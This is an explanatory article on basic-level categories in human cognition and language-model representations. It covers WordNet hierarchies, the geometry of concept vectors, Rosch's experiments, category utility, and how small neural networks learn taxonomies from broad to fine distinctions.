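# Category hierarchies and the basic level in language-model representations

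## Levels of categories and the geometry of word vectors

People sort things into categories at several levels of generality. The same pet is an animal, a dog and a poodle, but someone who meets it in the street will usually call it a dog. In experiments that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues published in 1976, people preferred names from this middle level and were quickest to confirm that a thing belonged to a category at that level. Psychologists call the middle level the *basic level*, and they call the human preference for it the *basic-level advantage*. "Animal" belongs to the *superordinate* level above it and "poodle" to the *subordinate* level below it.

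A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, predicts text using a long list of numbers, or vector, for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the direction for a broad category lies at right angles to whatever distinguishes the narrower categories inside it. Most of the geometric work is, like this result, about how categories nest inside one another. Such results don't show that models treat a middle level of the hierarchy as special, as people do.

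### WordNet as a yardstick

Much of this work takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English that George Miller and colleagues at Princeton began building by hand in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into about 117,000 sets, or *synsets*, and links each noun synset to its *hypernym*, the word for a broader category that includes it. For example, "dog" is a hypernym of "corgi", which makes "corgi" a *hyponym* of "dog".

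Mills, Bond and Levow (2018) point out in *Automatic Identification of Basic-Level Categories* that WordNet does not label the basic level. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen, 2020) treats this as a general defect of such databases, because "golden delicious", "apple" and "fruit" are all logically correct descriptions of a picture of a golden delicious, and the hierarchy gives no reason to prefer "apple".

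WordNet also has many layers that few people use. Between "dog" and "animal" come canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate (the biological group that contains the vertebrates). Rosch's experiments used only animal, fish and salmon, but Mills (2018), in *Labeling and Automatically Identifying Basic-Level Categories*, reports that WordNet has three layers between "animal" and "fish" and four more between "fish" and "salmon", including "teleost fish" and "soft-finned fish".

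WordNet is also not strictly a tree. *Sample usage for wordnet*, a documentation page for the Python toolkit NLTK, shows that "dog" has two direct hypernyms, "canine" and "domestic animal". The route from "dog" to "animal" takes two steps through "domestic animal" and seven through "canine". Researchers who need a tree have to cut one of these routes. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, keep the parents that make the tree deepest, drop the words they cannot use and rejoin the broken paths. Park and colleagues keep one parent and merge any parent that has a single child with that child. Both procedures are reasonable, but they make the levels in the finished tree depend partly on the researchers' choices.

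The basic level sits at different depths in different branches, so counting steps from the top will not find it either, and someone has to label it. Two members of Hollink and colleagues' team labelled 518 synsets for hand tools, fruit and musical instruments, and their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed, for example, about whether the basic level was "berry" or the more specific "strawberry" and "blackberry". Mills paid online workers to pick the basic word from a chain of hypernyms and had to offer "None" as an answer, since a chain such as function, polynomial, quadratic has no basic word.

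The choice of categories can even remove the level being studied. Park and colleagues keep only synsets with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which leaves 593 noun synsets. Fifteen of these fall under "animal", counting "animal" itself. They include "ungulate", "gallinaceous bird" (chickens and their relatives) and "bird", which Rosch's results place at the basic level, but they don't include "dog". The team found WordNet's subdivisions too unintuitive for their pictures of the animal category, so they had ChatGPT generate lists of mammals, birds, fish and so on, which they checked by hand.

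### From text to vectors

A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a fixed *vector*, an ordered list of numbers. This vector is the token's *input embedding*. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model that appears often in this literature, each vector has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using the text before it, and the vector at an intermediate layer is called a *hidden state*. "Dog" has a single input embedding, but its hidden state in "she walked the dog" differs from its hidden state in "he ate a hot dog".

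After the last layer, the vector at the final position stands for the whole context so far. The model compares it with another fixed set of vectors, the *unembedding vectors*, one for each token that could come next. The comparison is a *dot product*: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A formula known as softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

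Here λ(x) is the context vector for the text x, γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

The word *representation* covers all these vectors, and a finding about one kind need not hold for another. Park and colleagues, and Nava and Wyart, study unembedding vectors, which are convenient because each token has exactly one. However, this limits them to names that are a single token. The limit is most restrictive at the subordinate level, where names like "Granny Smith" have several words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the hidden state at the last token of a name, so it can include longer names such as "Babe Ruth".

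### Angles, spread and whitening

A made-up model with four words and three numbers per unembedding vector is enough to show the geometry:

| Word | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| chair | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| table | −3 | 0 | −1 |

The dot product of "dog" and "cat" is 9 − 1 + 0 = 8. Long vectors give large dot products, so to compare directions alone we divide the dot product by both lengths. The result is the *cosine*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (*orthogonal* vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. Every vector in the table has length √10, so the cosine is 0.8 for "dog" and "cat" and −0.9 for "dog" and "chair".

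A *concept vector* represents membership in a category. Researchers estimate it from the vectors of the category's member words, most simply by averaging them. For "animal", this average is (3, 0, 0). The step from "animal" to "dog" is then (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to the animal vector.

Moving the context vector towards animals in general therefore does not favour "dog" over "cat". If the context vector is (0.5, 1, 0), the scores are 2.5 for "dog", 0.5 for "cat" and −1.5 for each piece of furniture, which gives "dog" a probability of about 85% and "cat" about 12%. Raising the first number of the context vector from 0.5 to 1 makes both animals more likely, but the odds of "dog" against "cat" stay at about 7.4 to 1.

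*Principal components* describe how a set of vectors spreads out. The first is the direction in which the vectors vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. In the table, the first number has a variance of 9 and the other two have 0.5 each. The first principal component therefore separates animals from furniture. The other two components, which have equal variance, together separate "dog" from "cat" and "chair" from "table".

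*Whitening* is a linear transformation that evens out this spread, so that a set of vectors varies equally, and without correlation, in all directions. For example, suppose a vocabulary consists of the four vectors (2, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, −1). The first number varies more than the second, and the two tend to rise and fall together. Replacing every (x, y) with (x − y, y) turns the four vectors into (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which are the corners of a square. The transformation also changes angles. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which were 45 degrees apart, become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal.

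These changes to the word vectors need not alter the model's predictions. If each context vector (u, v) becomes (u, u + v) at the same time, every dot product between a context and a word stays the same, and so does every probability. Because a model's outputs do not determine which angles are the right ones, the researcher has to choose.

Park and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector and whiten over the whole vocabulary so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender (male or female) and language (French or English), should be orthogonal. When they only subtract the average, the parent and child directions are no longer orthogonal.

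The result also depends on which words are used to compute the whitening. Whitening the four-word table using only those four words gives every pair a cosine of −1/3, so "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "chair". A whitening fitted to a handful of words can therefore erase the hierarchy it was meant to reveal, although a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions does not collapse in this way.

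### Three claims about categories

Discussions of this geometry tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that categories are *readable*, meaning that a researcher can tell from a word's vector which broad and narrow categories the word belongs to. Geometrically, each category should have a direction along which its members score high and other words score near zero. In the ideal case that Park and colleagues analyse, all members score the same, so "cat" is as much an animal as "dog". They expect the scores in a real model to scatter around the ideal values. People, by contrast, show *typicality* effects, and rate a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Sakata and colleagues test readability by assigning a name such as "Osaka" to the parent whose concept vector has the largest dot product with the name's vector.

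The test has to use words that were not used to find the direction, because when each word's vector has 2,048 numbers, some direction will separate almost any fifty words from any other fifty, however arbitrary the grouping. Even success on new words is little evidence of a hierarchy. "Animal", "dog" and "things found in a kitchen" could each have a direction that picks out its members, with no orderly relation among the three directions.

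The *tree* claim is that the vectors for categories are arranged like the categories in a branching hierarchy. It has several versions. In one, vectors become less similar as distance in the tree grows, so "mammal" is closer to "bird" than to "chair". In another, *hierarchical orthogonality*, a parent's concept vector is at right angles to the difference between its child's vector and its own. Nava and Wyart use how often words occur near one another to predict a *hierarchical splitting geometry*, in which the largest principal components separate broad branches and smaller ones separate finer branches.

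The four-word table has all of these properties, but vectors can have some of them without the others. Suppose the vectors are instead (1, 3, 0) for "dog", (1, −3, 0) for "cat", (−1, 0, 3) for "chair" and (−1, 0, −3) for "table". The step from "animal" to "dog" is still orthogonal to the animal vector, but the largest components now make the fine distinctions. "Dog" is closer to "chair" (cosine −0.1) than to "cat" (cosine −0.8), so orthogonality alone does not place similar things near each other.

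The middle of the tree does not stand out in any of these versions. Orthogonality has the same form at every link from parent to child. In Nava and Wyart's theory, the main splits account for less and less variation further down the tree, so if any level stands out, it is the broadest one.

Only the claim that one level is *privileged* concerns the basic level, and it predicts a break somewhere in the middle of the hierarchy. Hollink and colleagues propose one form of this prediction but did not test it. They suggest that the vector of a basic-level concept should be more similar to the vectors of its subordinates than to those of its superordinate or siblings. For example, "dog" should be closer to "poodle" than to "animal" or "cat".

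When people list the properties of things, they list many more for "car" than for "vehicle", but only a few more for "sports car" than for "car". If word vectors reflect such properties, the average similarity among a category's members should rise sharply from "animal" to "dog" and hardly at all from "dog" to "poodle". *Category utility* turns the same idea into a score, which measures how much knowing an item's category improves guesses about its features, weighted by how common the category is. Knowing that something is a bird, for example, lets one guess that it has wings and lays eggs. The score should peak at a privileged level.

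The basic level's privilege might also lie outside the word vectors, in a model's choice of name when several would be correct. In either case, basic-level names tend to be short and common, so anyone who finds that "dog" stands out has to check whether other short, common words stand out just as much.

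## Human experiments on the basic level

Several different tasks identify the same middle level in people's category hierarchies. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, reported twelve experiments, most of them with American students. They started from the idea that certain attributes of real things tend to occur together. For example, an animal with feathers is far more likely to have wings than an animal with fur. The basic level should then be the most general level at which the members of a category share many attributes.

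### Attributes, movements and shapes

The first experiment used nine taxonomies, including tools, furniture, fruit and birds. Each taxonomy had one superordinate name, three names that the team expected to be basic, and two subordinate names for each of those three. Two hundred students listed attributes of the things named. Twenty students responded to each name, and each student saw names from only one level. The team kept an attribute if at least six of the twenty listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists, adding or removing an attribute only when all seven agreed.

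The judges left no attributes on the list for "furniture". The list for "chair" included legs, a seat, a back and several others. "Kitchen chair" added nothing to that list, and "living room chair" added only that it is large and soft and has a cushion.

In the second experiment, students described the movements they make when they use each thing. The team counted a movement if at least four of the twenty students described it at the same point in the same activity. Bending the knees to sit down on a chair therefore did not match bending them to put one's feet up on a desk. These are the judges' attribute counts and the movement counts for five of the nine taxonomies, averaged over the names at each level:

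| Taxonomy | Attributes: superordinate | Attributes: basic | Attributes: subordinate | Movements: superordinate | Movements: basic | Movements: subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Tree | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 17 | 13.0 | 17.0 |

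For tools, clothing and furniture, both counts jump from the superordinate to the basic level and then change little. Trees, fish and birds show no such jump. The team had expected "maple", "trout" and "sparrow" to be basic, because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that names for plants at the level of oak and maple tend to appear first in a language. For these students, however, "tree", "fish" and "bird" fit the same pattern as "chair", and the team treated them as basic in the later experiments.

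Rosch and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that city students know little about trees. Berlin pointed out to them that people who live in one place see only a few varieties of oak and maple, so the two kinds look more distinct to them than in a field guide to a whole continent. The team also suggested that Americans know more about mammals than about other animals, which would explain why "dog" is basic even though it is a narrower category than "bird" or "fish".

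The students worked from names, so their lists might reflect habits of speech. To check this, two more participants each listed the attributes of twenty real or pictured examples of nine basic-level things. Both listed every attribute on the judges' lists.

Comparing shapes depends even less on words. The team traced the outlines of 64 pictured objects, scaled them to the same size and laid one over another to measure their overlap. In 15 of 16 comparisons, outlines of objects in the same basic-level category overlapped more than outlines of objects that shared only a superordinate category. Outlines of objects in the same subordinate category usually overlapped even more, but this second gain was smaller than the first in all six cases the team could test.

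The team then drew the average of two outlines. Students named the object correctly in 25 of 32 drawings when both outlines came from the same basic-level category, such as two chairs. When the outlines came from different categories, such as a chair and a table, students picked the right superordinate no better than chance unless they could still recognise one of the two objects.

### Recognition and naming

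To measure recognition, Rosch and colleagues had students listen to a name and, half a second later, look at a colour photograph. The students pressed one key if the name was correct and another if it was wrong. A separate group of 15 students heard the names at each level. When the name was correct, they took an average of 535 milliseconds to respond at the basic level, 591 at the superordinate level and 659 at the subordinate level.

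Tanaka and Taylor (1991) point out in *Object Categories and Expertise* that the time people take to confirm a picture's name depends on the wrong names the experimenter mixes in. Confirming that a dog is a retriever takes longer if some of the other pictures show setters. Rosch's team always took the wrong names from a different superordinate category, so "delicious apple" might come before a picture of a chair. This should have made the subordinate questions easy, but people still answered them most slowly.

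The most lopsided result came from free naming, where students wrote down names for pictures of objects from all nine taxonomies and 1,595 of their 1,618 answers were at the basic level. They used basic names even in packets where only a subordinate name would have distinguished two pictures. Other students from the same courses knew the superordinate names and nearly all the subordinate names for fruit and man-made things.

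Word frequency does not explain why students avoided superordinates. The superordinate was the more common word in 9 of the 15 comparisons the team could make, yet students almost never used it. The team had no frequencies for subordinate names. Most of those names are phrases, so the preference for "chair" over "kitchen chair" could be partly due to length.

Gregory Murphy and Edward Smith dealt with this problem in 1982 by inventing both the objects and their names. They taught people names at three levels for 16 drawings of fictitious tools. The tools in a middle-level category shared most of their parts, while those in a superordinate category shared only a function, pounding or cutting. People confirmed the middle-level names fastest and the superordinate names slowest. The structure of a set of categories can therefore produce a basic-level advantage without familiar words.

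### Children and infants

Rosch and colleagues showed children three pictures and asked them to point to the two that were "the same kind of thing". Three-year-olds were right 99% of the time when the pair came from one basic-level category, such as two cats, but only 55% of the time when the pair shared only a superordinate category, such as a cat and a dog (chance was 33%). Four-year-olds scored 96% on the superordinate pairs. The three-year-olds could correctly name only 65% of the basic-level pairs, so they were not simply matching pictures by name.

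Older children did a harder task, sorting 16 pictures into groups. All but one child in each of kindergarten and first grade sorted the basic-level sets as adults do, but only half sorted the superordinate sets that way.

The test with three pictures has a weakness. When the matching pair were animals, the odd picture was always a vehicle. A child could put two cats together just by noticing that they were more alike than a cat and a car, without having to tell cats from dogs.

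The developmental psychologist Jean Mandler and her colleagues tested finer contrasts with infants under a year old. They let the infants handle toys from one category until the infants lost interest, then gave them a toy from another. The infants treated animals and vehicles as different, even when the toys were birds and aeroplanes of similar shape, but they did not separate dogs from rabbits. On this evidence, infants form broad categories before narrower ones.

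Other studies found the opposite. Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, cite an experiment in which three-month-olds distinguished pictures of tables from pictures of chairs or beds but showed no sign of distinguishing furniture from vehicles. Mandler responded to such results by arguing that infants respond to appearance when they look at pictures, whereas handling a toy reveals what kind of thing they take it to be. If so, the two kinds of study measure different abilities, and neither establishes which level comes first in general.

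The evidence on early words favors the basic level more consistently. When 30 three-year-olds named the pictures from the naming experiment, 269 of their 270 names were at the basic level. Even their mistakes were basic-level names, such as "blueberries" for grapes.

### Cue validity and category utility

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level by *cue validity*, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Wings, for example, are a good cue that something is a bird. To score a whole category, they added up the cue validities of its attributes. "Furniture" scores low because its members share almost no attributes, and "kitchen chair" scores low because other chairs have most of the same attributes.

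Murphy objected that the broadest category would always score highest, since anything with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. A toy world shows the source of the disagreement. It has two superordinates, each with two basic-level categories, and each basic-level category has two equally common subordinates. Each superordinate has one feature of its own, each basic-level category has four, and each subordinate has one, so each thing has six features.

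If we add up the cue validities of every feature that any member of a category has, the totals are 13 for the superordinate, 6.5 for the basic level and 3.25 for the subordinate, so the superordinate scores highest, as Murphy said. If we count only the features that all members share, the totals are 1, 4.5 and 3.25, and the basic level scores highest. Rosch's team meant shared attributes, so their explanation needs a rule about which attributes to count.

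Category utility needs no such rule. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, presented an early version, and Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, derived this formula from the gain in correct guesses about features:

CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

Here P(c) is the proportion of things that belong to category c, P(f) is the proportion of all things that have feature f, P(f | c) is the proportion of things in category c that have feature f, and the sum runs over all features.

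The squares come from assuming that people guess a feature as often as it occurs. If 60% of newspapers have a cover picture, someone who guesses "picture" 60% of the time will guess it correctly for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of newspapers. If 90% of tabloids have a cover picture, the same strategy gives 0.81 once the person knows that the paper is a tabloid. If a third of all newspapers are tabloids, the average gain is (0.81 − 0.36) / 3 = 0.15. Black ink adds nothing to the score because every newspaper has it.

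In the toy world, a basic-level category contains a quarter of all things. Its members certainly have the superordinate's one feature and the category's own four, which contribute 5 to the sum of P(f | c)². The features of the two subordinates each belong to half the members and contribute 0.25 apiece, for a total of 5.5. Without knowing the category, the corresponding sum is 1.625. The scores are:

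| Level | P(c) | Sum of P(f given c)² | Sum of P(f)² | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | 1/2 | 3.25 | 1.625 | 0.81 |
| Basic | 1/4 | 5.5 | 1.625 | 0.97 |
| Subordinate | 1/8 | 6 | 1.625 | 0.55 |

We learn the most about a thing from its subordinate category, but that category covers few things, while a superordinate category covers many things and we learn little about each from it. The basic level scores highest here because most of the features belong to it, but a small change would reverse this result. If every superordinate category had three features of its own instead of one, the superordinate level would score 1.31 and the basic level 1.22.

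The same thing happened when Corter and Gluck applied the formula to the attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. The basic level had the highest score in all nine cases, but they had treated each superordinate as if it included every object, which fixes its score at zero. When they added an imaginary second superordinate that shared no features with the original, the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine. "Apple", "peach" and "grapes" all scored lower than "fruit", which had three features that nothing else in the comparison had. When they gave the imaginary superordinate two of those features, "apple" and "peach" scored highest again. Which level scores highest therefore depends partly on what else the researcher includes in the comparison.

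The choice of squares matters less, because Corter and Gluck show that a version based on information theory, which measures how much a category reduces uncertainty about features, ranks categories in almost the same way. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) builds on their hypothesis and proposes that people learn the categories that carry the most information about the features of the things they encounter.

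### Experts and atypical members

One of Rosch's participants had been an aeroplane mechanic. He listed far more attributes of aeroplanes than the other students did, and he pictured them from underneath, where he had worked on the engines. Tanaka and Taylor followed up this observation by studying dog experts and birdwatchers with at least ten years of experience. Each group served as novices in the other group's subject.

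In their own subject, the experts listed almost as many new features for subordinates such as "robin" as for "bird". They were also about equally fast at the two levels when they checked names against pictures:

| Group and pictures | Subordinate | Basic | Superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms | 753 ms |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 ms | 737 ms | 826 ms |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 ms | 616 ms | 704 ms |
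| Bird experts, dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms | 665 ms |

In free naming, bird experts used subordinate names such as "robin" for 74% of the bird pictures, while dog experts named the breed in 40% of the dog pictures. Outside their own subject, the experts used subordinate names 21% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the two groups differ because birdwatching consists largely of identifying species, while dog experts mostly train, groom or breed one or two kinds of dog.

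Psychologists call this change a *downward shift*, but not all of them mean that the basic level itself has moved. If the basic level is the level people use first and most, "robin" has become at least as basic as "bird" for a birdwatcher. "Bird" is still the basic level if the term means the most general level at which things have similar shapes. Tanaka and Taylor prefer this second definition and conclude that expertise makes the subordinate level easier to use.

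Category utility only partly predicts their result. If each subordinate in the toy world had four features of its own, as many as a basic-level category, the basic level would still have the higher utility, 1.25 to 0.88, because each subordinate is only half as common. The *differentiation* hypothesis of Murphy and Hiram Brownell fits better. It says that people find a category easily when it is both informative and distinct from its neighbours. Experts know what sets a robin apart from a sparrow, so for them "robin" is both informative and distinct.

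The hypothesis also accounts for atypical members. Pierre Jolicoeur, Mark Gluck and Stephen Kosslyn found in 1984 that people first identify an ordinary bird as a bird, but an unusual one, such as a penguin, at the subordinate level. They called the level at which recognition starts the *entry point*. Rosch and colleagues had predicted this exception, reasoning that penguins and beanbag chairs differ so much from other birds and chairs that they form something like basic-level categories of their own.

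Even without expertise, knowing a particular face or object can move the entry point. Anaki and Bentin (2009), in *Familiarity effects on categorization levels of faces and objects*, found that people tended to identify faces and objects they knew in detail as individuals. They were slower and less accurate at placing these in basic or superordinate categories than they were with unfamiliar faces and objects.

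### Damage and time pressure

The basic-level advantage shifts to more specific categories for experts and for atypical category members such as penguins. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, found two conditions that shift it to more general categories. One was semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. Patients placed pictures in superordinate categories more accurately than in basic ones, so a patient might know that a picture shows an animal but not that it shows a dog. The other was having to answer very quickly, which also led healthy people to do better with "animal" than with "dog".

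These results count against the view that people first recognise a dog as a dog and only then infer that it is an animal. If they did, anyone who could no longer recognise a dog as a dog should also be unable to recognise it as an animal. Rogers and Patterson explain both the usual basic-level advantage and its reversal with a neural network in which similar things have similar representations. Coarse information about a dog is enough for the network to identify it as an animal, because similar things are animals too, but identifying it as a dog requires the network to distinguish dogs from similar animals.

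### What to look for in a language model

If a language model has a basic level in the human sense, similarity among its word vectors should jump at "dog" in one branch of the hierarchy and at "bird" or "tree" in others.

The jump need not appear in every layer. Iordan, Greene and colleagues (2015) measured how well patterns of brain activity represent categories at each level. The first visual areas represented subordinate categories best, mainly because pictures from the same narrow category share simple visual features. The difference between the subordinate and basic levels shrank in later areas.

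A model that names things as people do should call a robin a "bird" and a penguin a "penguin". The penguin is the more informative case, because a model that just prefers short, common words would say "bird" both times. The model should also be more likely to say "robin" in a conversation among birdwatchers. But a preference for basic-level names is weak evidence by itself, since language models learn from text written by people who have that preference. Invented categories like Murphy and Smith's are a stronger test, because the experimenter can control how long and how common the names are.

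A model might also learn broad distinctions before fine ones, or keep them longest when damaged. This would resemble the results from Mandler's infants and the patients with dementia, but it would not be evidence of a basic level, because any hierarchy whose largest differences lie between its broadest branches could produce the same order.

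## A small network that learns a taxonomy

Even a network small enough for a reader to follow each step of its training learns broad categories before narrow ones. The cognitive scientist David Rumelhart described the network in 1990, and the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland later adapted it to explain findings about children, adults and patients with dementia. Its representations separate plants from animals before they separate trees from flowers. However, a larger version activates the names "tree" and "flower" more strongly than "plant".

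### The Rumelhart network

Rumelhart started from an older model of memory by Ross Quillian, which stored facts in a branching hierarchy. McClelland and Rogers point out in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition* that such a model can store a fact about all animals, such as that they can move, only once, because a search upward from "canary" will find it. Rumelhart wanted a network to hold the same facts without a built-in hierarchy.

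The network has one input unit for each of eight things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and one for each of four relations (ISA, is, can and has). Its 36 output units stand for attributes, including names. When "canary" and "can" are on, the correct outputs are "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". For "canary" and "ISA", they are "living thing", "animal", "bird" and "canary".

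Each item unit feeds a layer of eight units, and the pattern of activity in that layer is the network's representation of the item. Another layer combines this pattern with the relation and feeds the outputs. Because every item has its own input unit, the input makes a robin no more like a canary than like an oak, so any similarity between items' representations has to come from the facts the network is trained on.

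In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) gave the connections small random weights and trained the network on all the true facts. After each example, backpropagation compared the outputs with the correct ones and changed every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error. After about 3,500 *epochs*, or passes through all the examples, every output was within 0.1 of its correct value of 0 or 1.

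Rogers and McClelland also stopped training at intervals to compare the eight representations. After 50 epochs these were all very similar. After 100 epochs the plants had separated from the animals, but the oak was still closer to the rose than to the pine. By 150 epochs the trees had separated from the flowers and the birds from the fish. Psychologists call this order *progressive differentiation*.

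The network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones because some weight changes add up and others cancel. Early in training, all four animals have almost the same representation. A change that strengthens "move" for the salmon therefore also strengthens it for the robin, which is correct. But a change that strengthens "fly" for the robin also strengthens it for the salmon, and the next example about the salmon reverses it. So the network learns "move" first. Once the later weights use the difference between plants and animals, errors about moving cause larger changes in the representations, which push the two groups further apart. The changes for "fly" stop cancelling only when the birds and the fish have also begun to separate.

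How quickly the network learns an attribute depends less on how many things have it than on what else those things have in common. Three of the eight things are yellow and only two have wings, but the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow. The two things with wings also share feathers, flying and the name "bird", so what the network learns about the robin helps it learn about the canary. The yellow things have little else in common. The network learns "grow" fastest of all, but this attribute doesn't help distinguish the eight things because they all have it.

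### How fast each distinction is learned

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this order exactly for a simpler network. It has one hidden layer, and its units are *linear*, meaning each one just adds up its weighted inputs. The input identifies an item and the output lists all its features, so there are no relation units.

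The training data then form a table with a column for each item and a row for each feature. A standard method, *singular value decomposition*, splits the table into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the features, and its *singular value*, s, measures how much of the table the pair accounts for. If the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode has positive values for the two animals and negative values for the two plants, and pairs this pattern with features such as moving. Two finer modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

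If the network starts with very small weights, it learns each mode independently of the others. The strength of a mode at time t is:

a(t) = s × exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the strength of the mode at the start, t counts passes through the data, and τ is a constant that is larger when each weight change is smaller. The strength follows an S-shaped curve from a₀ to s. For a long time it hardly changes, then it rises steeply and levels off. The time this takes is approximately:

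t ≈ (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

In this formula, the small number ε is both the mode's starting strength and the gap from s at which we count the mode as learned. The logarithm changes slowly with s, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to s, and a mode with twice the singular value takes about half as long to learn.

The S-shape depends on having two layers of weights. The strength of a mode is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second, and each grows in proportion to the other. As a result, the strength grows at a rate of 2a(s − a)/τ, which is close to zero both when a is small and when a has nearly reached s. With a single layer of weights, the rate would be (s − a)/τ, and the network would finish learning all the modes at about the same time instead of learning broad distinctions first.

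In the hidden layer, each mode has its own axis, perpendicular to the others, and the items spread out along that axis as the network learns the mode. Saxe and colleagues treat an item's position on the axis as its typicality, so the most typical birds lie at one end of the axis that separates birds from fish. After training, the items spread out most along the axes with the largest singular values.

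This arrangement already has the geometry researchers look for in language models. In a balanced tree, the vector from the average animal to the average bird lies along the bird-fish axis and is perpendicular to the vector for the average animal. A network that learns such a feature table will therefore have hierarchical orthogonality at every level, whether or not the table favours a basic level.

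### The toy world again

We can use the toy world from the discussion of category utility to show how large a lead the broad distinctions have. We call its two superordinates animals and furniture and treat each subordinate as one item. This gives eight items with six features each: one from the superordinate, four from the basic-level category and one of the item's own.

Two items in the same basic-level category share five features. Two that have only a superordinate in common share one, and an animal and a piece of furniture share none. To find the strength of a split, take any item and add up its shared features with every item on its own side, counting all six of its own. Then subtract its shared features with every item on the other side. The result is an *eigenvalue* of the similarity table, and its square root is the singular value:

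| Split | Calculation | Eigenvalue | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | 6 + 5 + 1 + 1 − 0 | 13 | 3.6 |
| Basic | 6 + 5 − 1 − 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Subordinate | 6 − 5 | 1 | 1 |

If every mode starts with a strength of 0.001, the equation for a(t) gives these percentages of final strength:

| Time, in units of τ | Superordinate split | Basic split | Subordinate split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 27% | 12% | 1% |
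| 1.2 | 61% | 31% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 73% | 2% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The network learns the superordinate split first and the basic split soon after. It takes much longer to learn the subordinate split because each item has only one feature that its nearest neighbour lacks.

Adding features at the basic level cannot reverse this order. Suppose each superordinate has a features of its own, each basic-level category has b and each subordinate has c. The eigenvalues are then 4a + 2b + c for the superordinate split, 2b + c for the basic-level split and c for the subordinate split. The first exceeds the second by 4a, so in a balanced tree like this one the network never learns the superordinate split more slowly than the basic-level split. Features that belong only to dogs also help separate animals from furniture, so they strengthen both splits.

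Category utility ranks the same levels differently. It puts the basic level above the superordinate level whenever 2b + c is greater than 4a. In the toy world, 2b + c is 9 and 4a is 4, so category utility is highest at the basic level even though the network learns the superordinate split first. We therefore can't conclude that a language model's training data lack a basic level just because the model learns broad distinctions first.

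Saxe and colleagues found that a network can learn the basic level first when basic-level categories have negative similarity, meaning that items with the features of one category tend to lack the features of the other. In the toy world, the network learns the basic split before the superordinate split only if items in neighbouring basic-level categories are less alike than items in different superordinates, so a dog would need to have less in common with a bird than with a chair.

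Unequal category sizes can also change the order. Suppose dogs and birds have ten members each, while furniture consists of one chair and one table, with the same numbers of features as before. The split between dogs and birds then has an eigenvalue of 41, and the strongest mode for furniture has an eigenvalue of 7. The network would learn to separate dogs from birds long before it learned what chairs and tables have in common. Real vocabularies are not balanced trees either, so broad splits may not come first in every branch.

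### How basic-level names come first

Rogers and McClelland argue that how easily the network learns a name depends on how often the name occurs and on how similar the things it covers are to one another and to their neighbours. So the first names it learns need not be "animal" and "plant", even if it separates animals from plants first.

They tested this with a larger network that had 21 items: four trees, four flowers, four birds, four fish and five mammals. They used separate relation inputs to prompt the network for an item's superordinate, basic or subordinate name. The mammals had no subordinate names, so the comparisons between levels use the other sixteen items.

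To choose realistic word frequencies, Rogers and McClelland counted names in recordings of two mothers talking to their young children. One mother used only 3 of the 40 subordinate names on the list. In every category, she used her most frequent basic-level name more often than the superordinate name. Rogers and McClelland therefore made each basic-level name three times as frequent in the network's training as each name at the other levels.

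Basic-level names had the highest average activation throughout training. Rogers and McClelland took the network's answer in free naming to be the most specific correct name with an activation above 0.7. After 200 epochs, no name had reached this threshold. After 2,000 epochs, the network gave the basic-level name for all sixteen items. Even so, the representations had developed from broad to fine. After 400 epochs, they separated plants from animals but mixed up the narrower groups.

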